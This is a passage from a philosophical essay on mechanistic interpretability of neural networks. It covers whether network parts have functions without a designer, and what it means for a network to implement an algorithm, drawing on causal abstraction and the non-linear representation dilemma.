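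Defenders of the ontic view reply that a description is good or bad only because it gets the mechanism right or wrong. Several philosophers have looked for a position between the two views. Glennan holds that explanations are descriptions of a causal structure that exists independently of minds. Phyllis Illari has tried to combine the demands of both sides. In 2014 Craver himself distinguished three senses of "explain": a mechanism explains, a text explains, and a person explains something to someone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also draws on both views, since it defines explaining as showing how a thing fits into the causal structure of the world.

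Hochstein concludes that the dispute is mostly about terminology. He is right about whether mechanisms exist, since both sides accept that they do. Bechtel's view is not instrumentalism, because it allows that a representation of a mechanism can be inaccurate. But there is still a disagreement about the standards an explanation must meet. Some philosophers hold that a scientific model can explain even if people barely understand it, while others think that a simple and inaccurate model can explain because of the insight it gives. They would disagree about whether a language model could be explained by an accurate list of ten million of its internal causes and effects, which would be too long for anyone to take in. They could still agree about every part of the network that the list mentions.

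Neither conception requires a designer. The ontic conception requires a phenomenon and its causes, and the epistemic conception adds someone who wants to understand the phenomenon. A designer might be that person, or might appear in the history of how the system came about, but the account of how the system works would be the same without one.

*Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) recounts how Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit for detecting curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters across five layers. Its early units respond to simple edges, later ones join these into lines, and the last join lines into curves. To test whether the units were instead responding to particular curved objects, the researchers tried artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the units still responded. One of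 the team then built a copy of the circuit, setting its weights by hand to follow the same structure, and its responses closely resembled the original's.

The same explanation fits both the curve detectors in the original, which nobody intended, and the copy, whose every part somebody intended. Similar responses alone would not establish this, as the example of the clock and pizza algorithms showed, but the researchers had traced the structure through the original's weights before they copied it.

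### Carrying the idea over to networks

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, because training gives parts specialised roles that programmers do not usually anticipate. They recommend breaking a capacity into smaller ones, locating each in part of the system, and putting the pieces back together to see whether they produce the behaviour. One benefit is that mechanisms can explain surprising failures. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

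A neural network may not be the kind of thing that can have a mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2026) considers the objection that a full mechanistic explanation must include the physical parts. A network is a mathematical specification, and the chips that run it usually have no physical part that corresponds to a single unit. Rabiza answers that explanations of networks are "mechanism sketches", which describe the functional organisation and leave out the hardware. He leaves open whether networks are mechanisms in the full sense.

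The objection seems weaker for a running network than for a specification on paper. When researchers replace an activation, they change a number stored in physical memory, and the network outputs a different word. Rabiza's other argument does involve designers, since it holds that people make computing systems to compute and that we can assess the systems by that purpose. But this is the purpose of the whole system, and he agrees that the designers often did not foresee what its parts would do.

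Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the mechanists' ideas into a definition of the field. An explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions.

- *Model-level*: it concerns the network itself, which in a language model gives probabilities for the next token, and not the surrounding system of prompts, tools and repeated calls.
- *Ontic*: it cites real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" describes a chain of causes, but fails because there is no aether.
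- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" cites something real but gives no steps.
- *Falsifiable*: some possible result would count against it.

They contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with "telic" ones, which cite a purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood." By this definition, a designer's intention, even where one existed, could not serve as the causal-mechanistic explanation.

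The ontic condition is the problematic one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "epistemic" for explanations whose posits may not correspond to reality, and say that someone who rejects realism may be able to offer only these. Bechtel does not use the word this way, so their distinction is closer to the one between realism and instrumentalism. A researcher also cannot check the condition in advance, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask only that the entities be real to the best of our knowledge. They support the claim that the entities are real with a version of the argument that a theory's success would otherwise be a miracle.

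They also class Varma and colleagues' account of grokking as non-ontic, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of circuit efficiency. That looks harsh, since the account also posits two competing circuits, and whether those circuits exist is a factual question.

Their demand for a chain without gaps also needs careful reading, because every explanation leaves things out. This point has come up in a debate about whether networks can explain the brain's visual system. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defend such networks as "runnable abstractions", simplified models that can still perform the task. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* (2025), Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, including Craver, reply to both sides that all models are abstract and partly false. They judge a model by whether it is accurate about the features its users attribute to the brain. Nobody claims that a layer has as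 many units as a brain area has neurons, so a mismatch in those numbers is no objection. Some do claim that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas. But activity from early visual areas reproduced one network's performance only when researchers matched it to a high layer, which counts against that claim.

The same standard suits explanations of networks. McCracken and colleagues' general account of modular addition omits how a given network combines its inputs, which is not a flaw as long as nobody presents the account as the whole procedure. The clock explanation made a definite claim about how the inputs are combined, so measurements of that step could count against it.

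### Who draws the boundaries?

The main objection to realism about mechanisms is that people's interests decide where a mechanism begins and ends. A mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour and, as Franklin-Hall puts it, behaviours have to be "picked out by us". She concludes that levels also depend on minds as well as on the world, because one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a component of the mechanism for the chosen behaviour. Craver accepted much of this in 2013, when he defended a perspectival view on which the mechanisms scientists see in a system depend on the phenomena they have chosen to explain.

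Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the best explanation of a network depends on what someone wants to use it for. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a coarser explanation than someone who wants a guarantee about its behaviour. Some writers go further and judge explanations only by their usefulness.

Realists reply that choosing a question does not create its answer. Someone who asks for the shortest road between two towns does not decide how long it is. If we ask how the addition network gets its sums right, the answer includes five frequencies and hardly involves the sixth. If we ask what its first step computes, the answer includes all six. People chose both questions, but they could not choose how removing the five frequencies would affect the test loss. Later researchers were interested in clocks, but they still found discs where there should have been circles.

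I think of this as a good reply to one worry that leaves another untouched.

Quarter-neurons are a problem even when everyone agrees on which behaviour to explain, because several ways of dividing the cell provide true explanations of that behaviour.

Hochstein's defence of mechanisms against the charge of looseness does not remove this difficulty. Critics say that if the definition is broad enough to cover everything, calling something a mechanism tells us nothing. He answers that every natural system changes over time, but not just any equation describes how a given system changes. Likewise, even if everything is a mechanism, most descriptions of a particular mechanism will be wrong. That is true, and it answers the worry that every trained network has a mechanism in a trivial sense. But it doesn't rule out the description in terms of quarter-neurons, which is accurate but unhelpful.

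A realist about features can accept that quarter-neurons exist, but needs the stronger claim that some divisions follow the way the network works and others don't. The addition network offers some support for this claim. If we sorted its neurons by their position in the file, each quarter of the list would pass Craver's test. Sorting them by frequency also gives groups that pass, but it gives a simple rule for what each of most of the neurons contributes to the answer as well, which sorting by position does not. This difference is due to the weights and doesn't depend on who is looking. Franklin-Hall could still ask why simple rules should mark out the real parts, and who decides what counts as simple. Mutual manipulability can't settle these questions, so the case for one division over another has to rest on other evidence.

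## Do parts need a designer to have functions?

Biologists often decide where one part ends and another begins by asking what the part is for. The chambers, valves and muscle of the heart count as one organ because together they pump blood, whereas a quarter of a nerve cell isn't for anything in particular. Researchers talk about networks in the same way, for instance when they say that an induction head is for continuing repeated text. If that is literally true, it might help to choose between the rival divisions that pass Craver's test. A sceptic can object that nobody ever intended the head to do this:

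1. The parts of an artefact have the functions that their makers gave them.
2. A trained network is an artefact.
3. No maker gave functions to the parts that form inside it during training.
4. So those parts have no functions, and people who say what they are for are projecting a purpose onto them.

According to Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations*, many naturalists after Darwin dismissed all purpose in living things, except the purposes in minds, as a projection of human psychology. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, gives the example of Jupiter, whose gravity may have swept up many meteors that would otherwise have hit the Earth. Nobody thinks that protecting the Earth is Jupiter's function, except as a figure of speech. If the argument from missing intent is right, the induction head also has a function only as a figure of speech.

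### Makers and their intentions

The first premise has serious defenders. Amie Thomasson argues that an object belongs to an artefact kind, such as chairs, only if its maker had a substantive idea of what that kind is, intended to make one and largely succeeded. Makers as a group therefore can't be badly wrong about chairs, though chemists could be badly wrong about gold. Her thesis is about kinds of object, but it extends easily to parts. A watchmaker who puts in a spring to drive the hands knows what the spring is for, because the watchmaker's decision determines its function.

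Intentions also explain how a part can have a function it has never performed. Many early flying machines never left the ground, but their wings were still for lift, even if no earlier wing of the same design had lifted anything. It made sense to ask what was wrong with the wings.

Daniel Dennett thinks natural selection can produce designs without a designer, although his design stance also seems to support the premise. To take this stance towards a thing is to predict its behaviour by assuming that it will work as designed. Somebody who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven without needing to know whether it contains a spring or a battery. If it stays silent, they call it broken, which makes sense only if it was supposed to ring. Dennett takes the same stance towards hearts and eyes because he thinks natural selection designed them. He also denies that inventors have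 final authority over what their inventions are for.

A product can acquire uses that its inventor didn't intend. Aspirin went on sale as a painkiller, and many people now take it to prevent blood clots. Parts cause more trouble than whole products for intentionalists, who hold that functions come from people's intentions. Bakers raised bread with sourdough for thousands of years before anyone knew that it contained yeast. They intended the sourdough to raise the bread, but they can't have intended anything about the yeast cells, which produce the gas. An intentionalist would have to say that the yeast had no function in the sourdough until somebody identified it, which is hard to believe.

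Even when designers do choose a part, their reason for choosing it may not explain what it contributes. He et al. trained a network to add modulo 23, using the common function that replaces negative sums with zero. Designers usually include such a function because, without something non-linear, a stack of layers can do no more than a single layer. After training, they swapped it for other functions and changed nothing else. With the absolute value or the square, the network still got every sum right. With the cube, which is also non-linear, it got 3.6% right, no better than guessing. This is because the original function equals half of x plus half of |x|. When the network adds up the contributions of its 512 neurons, the half-x terms cancel out, so the output depends almost entirely on the absolute value.

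On the second premise, a trained network is certainly an artefact in the sense that people produced it on purpose. A sheepdog is also an artefact in this sense, as the product of generations of breeding, but no breeder gave its heart the job of pumping blood. The first premise is plausible for things like watches, which people build to a plan that covers the parts, but not for everything that people produce on purpose. The argument needs "artefact" to mean the same thing in both premises.

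The third premise is mostly true. Designers do assign jobs to some parts, such as the units of a concept bottleneck, but nobody assigned frequency 14 to the network that adds modulo 113. Even if developers intend every part, whatever it turns out to be, to help lower the error, that intention would give every part the same function. It would not distinguish a part for recognising French from a part for recognising Portuguese.

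### Functions as contributions

In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that leaves out purposes. On his account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The part must be able to make that contribution, and an adequate analysis of the capacity must appeal to it. The heart's function is to pump blood relative to an analysis of how the body circulates oxygen, but it might be to make a noise relative to an analysis of how doctors diagnose heart disease.

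This carries over easily to networks. The capacity is adding modulo 113, and the part is the set of ten directions in the neuron layer, which carries sine and cosine signals at five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed those directions, the network did worse than guessing. Their analysis gives the directions a role regardless of who made the network or what the maker intended. The analysis may need revision because later measurements cast doubt on its account of the middle step, but new evidence about the maker's intentions would not be a reason to revise it.

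Critics complain that the causal-role account counts too many things as functions. Bourgeois argues that Cummins's conditions allow nearly any effect in a system of even slight complexity to be a function. Jupiter might then have one after all, relative to the solar system's capacity to keep the Earth intact. Cummins answers that an analysis is worth giving only when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the parts' organisation explains much of the system's capacity. The Jupiter analysis meets these criteria poorly, because it describes only one large planet deflecting some rocks. The addition network meets them better, because no single wave can add two numbers. But the criteria are matters of degree, and Cummins doesn't say how fully an analysis must meet them.

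A more practical worry is that sparse autoencoders, and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem as a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a great many comparisons without correcting for chance.

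That is projection in the ordinary sense. Researchers who do it see something that isn't there, and they are wrong about what the parts contribute. Knowing what a designer intended would not correct the mistake. Méloux and colleagues propose testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain the result is. An untrained copy of the same network is one obvious comparison.

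Causal-role functions are limited in that they supply no standard of correctness. Suppose researchers find the part of a language model that produces unwanted mentions of goblins. Producing those mentions is the part's function relative to the model's capacity to mention goblins, and the part performs that function very well.

### Functions as reasons for being there

A part's selected-effect function explains why the part exists. There are stomachs today, for example, because earlier stomachs digested food. In 1973, Larry Wright proposed understanding functions through such histories. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the idea into theories on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts make a noise as well as pumping blood, but the noise didn't help our ancestors survive, so it isn't a function of the heart.

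Such functions are normative in the limited sense that they set a standard that a thing can fail to meet. Capraru repeats Millikan's example of sperm, which exist because some sperm fertilise eggs, although most never do. A diseased heart that can no longer pump is still supposed to pump. Unlike Cummins's account, this one gives "malfunction" a meaning.

In its traditional form, the selected-effects theory requires reproduction, but training adjusts one set of weights repeatedly and produces no offspring. The parts of a newly trained network would therefore have no selected-effect functions. A defender of the argument from missing intent could use this result to argue that the parts may contribute something but aren't *for* anything.

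Justin Garson's generalised theory, published in 2017, removes the requirement. On his view, a part's function is an activity that led to the part being copied more, or lasting longer, than others in the same population. His main example is the developing brain, which forms more connections between nerve cells than it keeps. The connections compete, and some last because of what they do, though none reproduces.

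Connections on the same cell affect each other's chances of survival, so Garson counts them as a population in the sense his account requires. He uses this requirement to answer the objection that hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, though nobody thinks a rock's hardness has a function. One rock's survival makes no difference to another's, so the rocks are not such a population.

Copying does happen later, when the network is released. If a company trains several models and releases the best, it copies that model's weights onto thousands of machines. An induction head in one of the copies is there partly because the same head helped the original do well, which is close to what Millikan requires. But the company copies the whole file, including the useless parts, so somebody would still have to work out which parts made the model worth copying.

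### Is training a process of selection?

Training counts as selection in Garson's sense only if it involves a population of things that differ and whose activity affects each other's chances of lasting. Modular addition is the easiest place to look for such a population, because the candidates, which are frequencies, are present from the start. Any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so a network's random starting weights contain every frequency to some degree.

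In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks to add modulo 59. A network can use 29 possible frequencies for this task, each corresponding to a circle of numbers, and typically three to five survived training. The stronger a frequency was in the starting weights, the more often it survived (correlation 0.85). When the researchers boosted one frequency far above the rest before training, it nearly always survived, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did.

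The selected-effect reading can hold even if frequency 14 lasted because it happened to start out large. The reading requires that the frequency lasted because it helps with addition, and the head start that He and colleagues described works only through gradient descent, which enlarges a frequency because that lowers the error. Chance provides the differences between frequencies, much as mutation does between organisms, and what each frequency does for addition then determines how fast it grows.

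The evidence for competition is mixed. When all weights start small, He and colleagues found, each frequency in a neuron grows at first as if the others weren't there. Garson's reply about the rocks would therefore rule out calling this early stage selection. Later, weight decay removes the losing frequencies, probably because the leading frequency has by then removed most of the error, and little is left to keep the others growing while decay continues to shrink them. If so, the success of one frequency reduces the others' chances, and from then on the process is selection in Garson's sense.

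Ding and colleagues' experiments support this. All the frequencies survived without weight decay, and the number gradually fell as weight decay increased. More frequencies survived when the network had more dimensions for representing each number, as more food might support more species.

The analogy with species is imperfect. The surviving frequencies also depend on each other, since the network couldn't add with only one of them and needed three to bring the error close to zero. Extinct frequencies can sometimes return, too. When Ding and colleagues started a network with a single frequency and set the rest to zero, training brought some of the others back, and the network ended up with four.

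Gradient descent can do this because it computes useful changes directly, so they don't have to arise by chance. Natural selection has a similar effect, because a population that keeps the better of many small random changes moves, on average, in roughly the direction gradient descent would take. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (Frank, 2025) even treats natural selection as trial-and-error learning that designs circuits.

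A more important question is whether training has a population of circuits to select from. In the online discussion of *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, one contributor argues that an untrained network almost certainly has no neuron that responds to dogs, because there are too many possible functions for any network to contain most of them in advance. Training therefore has to build a dog detector rather than find one among the starting parts and keep it, as it keeps a frequency. Garson's theory might still apply if half-formed detectors competed with each other during training, but nobody has a list of candidates like the one mathematics provides for modular addition.

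*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026) reaches a similar difficulty from the other direction. CarolusRenniusVitellius first thought of circuits as "units of selection" and assumed that drawing their boundaries was a detail to fill in later. He or she now thinks the boundaries are the real problem, because the Darwinian picture makes very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment.

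The addition networks show how much depends on this choice. In He and colleagues' network for modulus 23, each neuron ends up with one of eleven frequencies, so the other ten lose in that neuron. But every frequency wins in some neuron, so none loses in the network as a whole. In Ding and colleagues' networks, most frequencies disappear entirely from the network's representation of the numbers.

In an incomplete proposal, CarolusRenniusVitellius starts by looking for things that training selects together, and treats those as circuits. A realist would welcome this, because training presumably wouldn't select quarter-neurons and other arbitrary groupings as units. But gradient descent adjusts every weight separately, and weights can change together just because they respond to the same data. At present, it is reasonable to say that frequencies in small addition networks have selected-effect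 functions, but premature to say so of most circuits in language models.

### A chip that no engineer designed

In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson produced a working electronic circuit by artificial evolution. He used a ten-by-ten corner of a chip made of simple cells whose settings and connections a program can change. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. A computer began with fifty random configurations, tried each on the actual chip, and bred the next generation from the better ones with random changes. After thousands of generations, the chip told the two tones apart almost perfectly.

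Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. Most of the hundred cells were unnecessary, since he could fix their outputs without any effect. Several of the cells that did matter had no connected path to the output, so they must have influenced the rest by some physical route that doesn't appear in a wiring diagram. The circuit worked less well in another corner of the same chip, and it was sensitive to temperature.

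The makers of this chip's cells designed them as digital logic gates to work in step with a clock. Thompson gave the circuit no clock, and evolution exploited the cells' analogue behaviour, so explaining the circuit by the makers' intentions would get it wrong. On Cummins's account, the cells, including the unconnected ones, have the functions that Thompson's tests revealed. The traditional selected-effect theory gives a similar answer, because there was a real population with real copying. The chip is therefore an artefact whose parts have functions that nobody intended, even in the sense of function that involves purpose. To save the first premise, an intentionalist would have to deny that the cells do anything *for* the circuit, even though holding their outputs constant makes it fail.

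Thompson's chip shows that a part can have a function no designer intended, so a lack of intent wouldn't by itself deprive the parts of a trained network of functions. The chip doesn't settle whether those parts have functions, because trained networks have no breeding population.

### By-products

Some parts do real things but exist only as by-products of other parts. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin illustrated this with St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Any dome built this way leaves tapering spaces between the arches, called spandrels, whether or not the builders want them. The mosaics in the spandrels at St Mark's fit so well that a viewer might wrongly conclude that the builders wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of making the same mistake by inventing a purpose for every trait, when some, such as the human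 chin, may just be by-products of how other parts grow.

He and colleagues' analysis of modular addition contains a very clear spandrel. They simplified the network by having each neuron square its input. At each frequency, the score for a candidate answer c is then proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c))

The first term on the right peaks at the correct answer. The other two peak at 2a and 2b, which are irrelevant to the question. When the network adds 5 and 4 modulo 23 and uses all its frequencies equally, the correct answer, 9, scores 10.5 on a convenient scale. The answers 10 (twice 5) and 8 (twice 4) each score 4.75, and every other answer scores −1.

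A network that adds by squaring sums of waves produces the bumps at 10 and 8 along with the correct peak. It is not also checking for doubles, though someone who found the bumps without knowing the algebra might suppose so. The bumps have no selected-effect function, because training kept them only as a side effect of something useful. They also have no causal-role function relative to addition, since they only narrow the margin.

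By-products can acquire functions later. The surplus information in Mahinpei and colleagues' concept bottleneck model could have done so, because a second network learned to use it. If the two networks had trained together from then on, that information might have lasted because the second network used it, and under Garson's theory it would then have a function.

The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models is a more awkward case, because the reward for the "Nerdy" personality usually favoured it. The parts responsible probably owe some of their strength to this reward, so if this kind of training is selection, mentioning goblins is part of their function. They would then be doing what they were selected to do, even though they malfunction by OpenAI's standards. The spread of the habit to answers without the Nerdy prompt looks more like a spandrel, since the reward wasn't meant for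 those answers.

### Three networks with identical weights

Three files could contain exactly the same weights for a network that adds modulo 113. The first could come from ordinary training, the second from a mathematician who worked out which waves to use and wrote the weights by hand, and the third from a random number generator, by an accident so unlikely that it will never happen. The third network resembles Donald Davidson's Swampman, an imaginary double of Davidson that comes into being by accident in a swamp.

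The three give the same output for every input. Removing the five frequencies ruins all of them equally, and any part that passes Craver's test in one passes it in the others. The theories of function still disagree about them.

| Are the five frequencies for adding? | Trained | Written by hand | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maker's intention | No | Yes | No |
| Selected effect (Garson) | Yes, if the frequencies competed | Only through the author's intention | No |

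"Yes" in the first row means only that the frequencies contribute to addition. The answer for the handwritten network is qualified because many theories of this type, including Millikan's and Capraru's, cover artefacts by counting the maker's intentions as an explanation of why a part exists.

Suppose a memory fault erases one frequency in each of the three networks, making them all less reliable in the same way. A selected-effect theorist will say that a part of the trained network no longer does what it is for, while the chance network has merely changed. Many people find this absurd, since the same repair would fix both. The theory gets stranger if, before the fault, somebody copies the chance network because it adds so well. The copies' parts could then have functions by Millikan's standard, though the original's have none.

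Capraru accepts that Swampman's organs have no purposes and cites Neander's argument that this is less counterintuitive than it seems. The position is defensible because these functions are supposed to explain how a part came to be there. "The frequencies are there because they help with addition" is true of the trained network but false of the chance network, because addition played no part in producing it.

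Much of the ordinary talk about faults doesn't depend on the parts' history, though. If someone uses the chance network as a calculator, they have a standard for the whole network, and a part is at fault when it stops doing what correct sums depend on. Likewise, the makers' intentions for a trained model as a whole, together with the causal roles of its parts, are enough for us to call the part that produces goblins a problem, although nobody had intentions about that part. The standard depends on what the makers or users want, so two groups with different aims could disagree about whether a part is faulty and both be right about what it does.

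The sceptic's conclusion is therefore true only if "function" means "function that a maker assigned", in which case it repeats the third premise. The claim that this head raises the probability of the word that followed the current word last time requires neither a designer nor a history, and interventions can test it. The claim that the network has this head because continuing repeated text lowered the error in training is about the past. The finished weights can't establish it, since a network produced by chance could have the same weights. Researchers would need copies of the network saved at different stages of training, or they would have to change the training and see whether the head still forms. Theories that derive what a part means from the function it was selected for also need a history.

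Once the weights and the input are known, a network's training history adds nothing to predictions of what it will do. The history is useful when people know less. If they know only that a network was trained for a long time with weight decay, they have some reason to expect organised parts that help with the task, which they wouldn't have if the weights were random.

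## When does a network really run an algorithm?

Explaining what each component contributes is usually part of explaining a whole procedure. When Nanda and colleagues described frequencies and rotations, they claimed that the network runs a particular algorithm for addition. But a network contains only numbers, so the claim depends on a mapping between some of its activations and steps of the algorithm. Philosophers noticed decades ago that such mappings are easy to find.

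### Rocks and walls

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. John Searle similarly argued that, by the usual definition, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must have the same structure as the program. Both were attacking the idea that having a mind is just a matter of running the right program, and neither believed that walls process words.

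The argument works for the sum 5 + 4 modulo 7, which a program can compute by starting at 5 and counting up four steps: 5, 6, 0, 1, 2.

1. A rock is never in exactly the same overall state twice, because its molecules keep moving.
2. At five successive seconds, it is therefore in five different states.
3. Pair the first state with 5, the second with 6, and so on up to the last, which is paired with 2.
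4. Under this pairing, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order.
5. If that is all it takes to run a program, the rock has worked out that 5 + 4 is 2.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the fifth step requires too little. Given 3 and 4 instead, the program would have started at 3 and ended at 0. The pairing covers only the states the rock actually went through, so it gives no reason to think the rock would have done the equivalent. A proper mapping must also hold for the states the system could have been in.

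Chalmers saw that this was still too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock and a dial. We can let the dial's position stand for a program's starting state and the clock's reading for the number of steps taken, then label each combination with the state the program would be in. The object would then count as running any program that takes no input. But a program's state usually has several parts, such as a running total and a count of the steps left. Chalmers therefore required each part to correspond to a separate part of the object, and those parts of the object to affect each other as the program requires. A rock is very unlikely to meet that condition.

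For an ordinary computer, engineers decide in advance which voltages count as 1, and the software that translates a program into machine instructions determines where to store each variable. Designer intent therefore fixes the mapping before anyone runs Chalmers's test, but it doesn't make the mapping correct, since a faulty machine built to the same plan would fail. Nobody has such a plan for the inside of a trained network, so researchers have to search for a mapping, and a wide enough search may find one that fits for the wrong reasons.

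### Causal abstraction

Chalmers's requirement has a modern, more exact form in the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for working out each variable from the others. To intervene on a model is to fix one of its variables at a chosen value and let the rest run. In the basic version of the theory, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units, and some units may be left over. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i on those groups,

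translation of (the network's state after i) = the algorithm's state after (translation of i)

So changing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm. The definition also assigns units to variables because this agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

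In practice, a variable is often spread over many units that also carry other information. Researchers handle this with an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers without losing information. They then propose that certain entries in the new list hold the algorithm's variable.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, using two middle units:

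first unit = a + b + 3c

second unit = a + b − c

output = the average of the two units

The hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b and then adds c. Neither unit holds a + b, but this alignment map recovers it:

s = (first unit + 3 × second unit) / 4

t = (first unit − second unit) / 4

Here s equals a + b and t equals c. To test the hypothesis, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. They replace the base's value of s with the source's, convert the new list back into activations, and let the network finish.

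| Run | First unit | Second unit | s | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Source: 6, 1, 5 | 22 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Base with the source's s | 19 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 11 |

The algorithm predicts 7 + 4 = 11, and the network outputs 11. If s had not affected the sum, the output would have stayed at 9. If s had held only a, the output would have been 13. The test requires the map, because swapping the first unit alone gives 11.5 and swapping the second alone gives 9.5.

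Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, across many pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) follows the usual interpretation that a high score means the network faithfully implements the hypothesized algorithm.

Researchers don't know the map for a real network in advance, so they train one. In distributed alignment search, they freeze the network's weights, adjust the map by gradient descent until swaps produce the predicted outputs, and then measure accuracy on new swaps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in transformed coordinates. Patching a single neuron is often the special case in which the map leaves the activations unchanged.

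A false hypothesis can fail this test. Suppose a rival hypothesis is that the three-number network first computes b + c. For the swap above, it predicts 2 + 6 = 8. If the base were 1, 4, 4 instead, it would predict 1 + 6 = 7. But the middle layer does not preserve the difference between a and b, so both bases put the same values, 17 and 1, in its units. No map of that layer could therefore produce 8 in one case and 7 in the other.

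### The theorem

Real networks seldom lose information so completely. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that performs the task.

One assumption is input-injectivity, which means that no two inputs produce exactly the same activations in any layer. The three-number network violates it. Transformers with random starting weights satisfy it with probability 1, ignoring rounding, and Sutter and colleagues found no matching activations among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network. Another assumption is output-surjectivity, which means that for every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations would produce that answer, even if no input leads to that setting.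 Sutter and colleagues also assume that all possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order with space left over.

The proof is easier to follow if we add a third middle unit to the three-number network. This unit holds a very weak copy of the number a, which the output ignores. Each input then produces different values in the middle layer, so we can construct a map for the b + c hypothesis.

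1. Rewrite the activations for each input as a list in which every entry, on its own, identifies the whole input, like a serial number. The entry said to hold b + c does determine b + c, but it determines a as well.
2. Swap that entry between two runs. The result is a mixed list that no ordinary input produces, with one entry from 6, 1, 5 and the others from 2, 3, 4.
3. The inverse map has to turn this mixed list into some activations, and nothing so far determines which. Choose activations that make the network output 8, as the hypothesis predicts. Output-surjectivity guarantees that there are some.
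4. Do the same for every other mixed list, always choosing activations that have not yet been used.

The b + c hypothesis now passes every swap, and so would a + c with a different map. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer, because the map supplies the rest. Requiring swapped activations to look normal would not help much. The map could choose activations extremely close to those of an ordinary input whose answer is 8, and such tiny changes usually leave the answer the same.

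Putnam's pairing fails when the input changes, but this construction gives the predicted result for every input and every swap. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) therefore see it as a stronger triviality argument than the old ones.

### Can anyone find these maps?

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear one that rotates the activations, and a non-linear one made from a reversible neural network.

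In the first task, the network saw two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items were equal in both pairs or in neither. It had three layers of 16 units and was right more than 99% of the time. One candidate algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, and another works out only the left-hand comparison as a separate step. With linear maps, both algorithms scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which might suggest that the comparisons become hard to find there. But with non-linear maps, both scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

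A third algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map. The map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but it never got above 55% on 1.28 million. Geiger and colleagues take the experiments to show how hard the required maps are to learn, but that is true only of the third algorithm.

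The second task used four Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four. The maps scored 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the two smallest models, the maps scored lower after training than before it.

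The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so the results on untrained models are separate evidence, and they are more worrying. An untrained model has no method for working out who received the mango, so the method must have come from the map, which was trained on a million swaps.

### Linear maps

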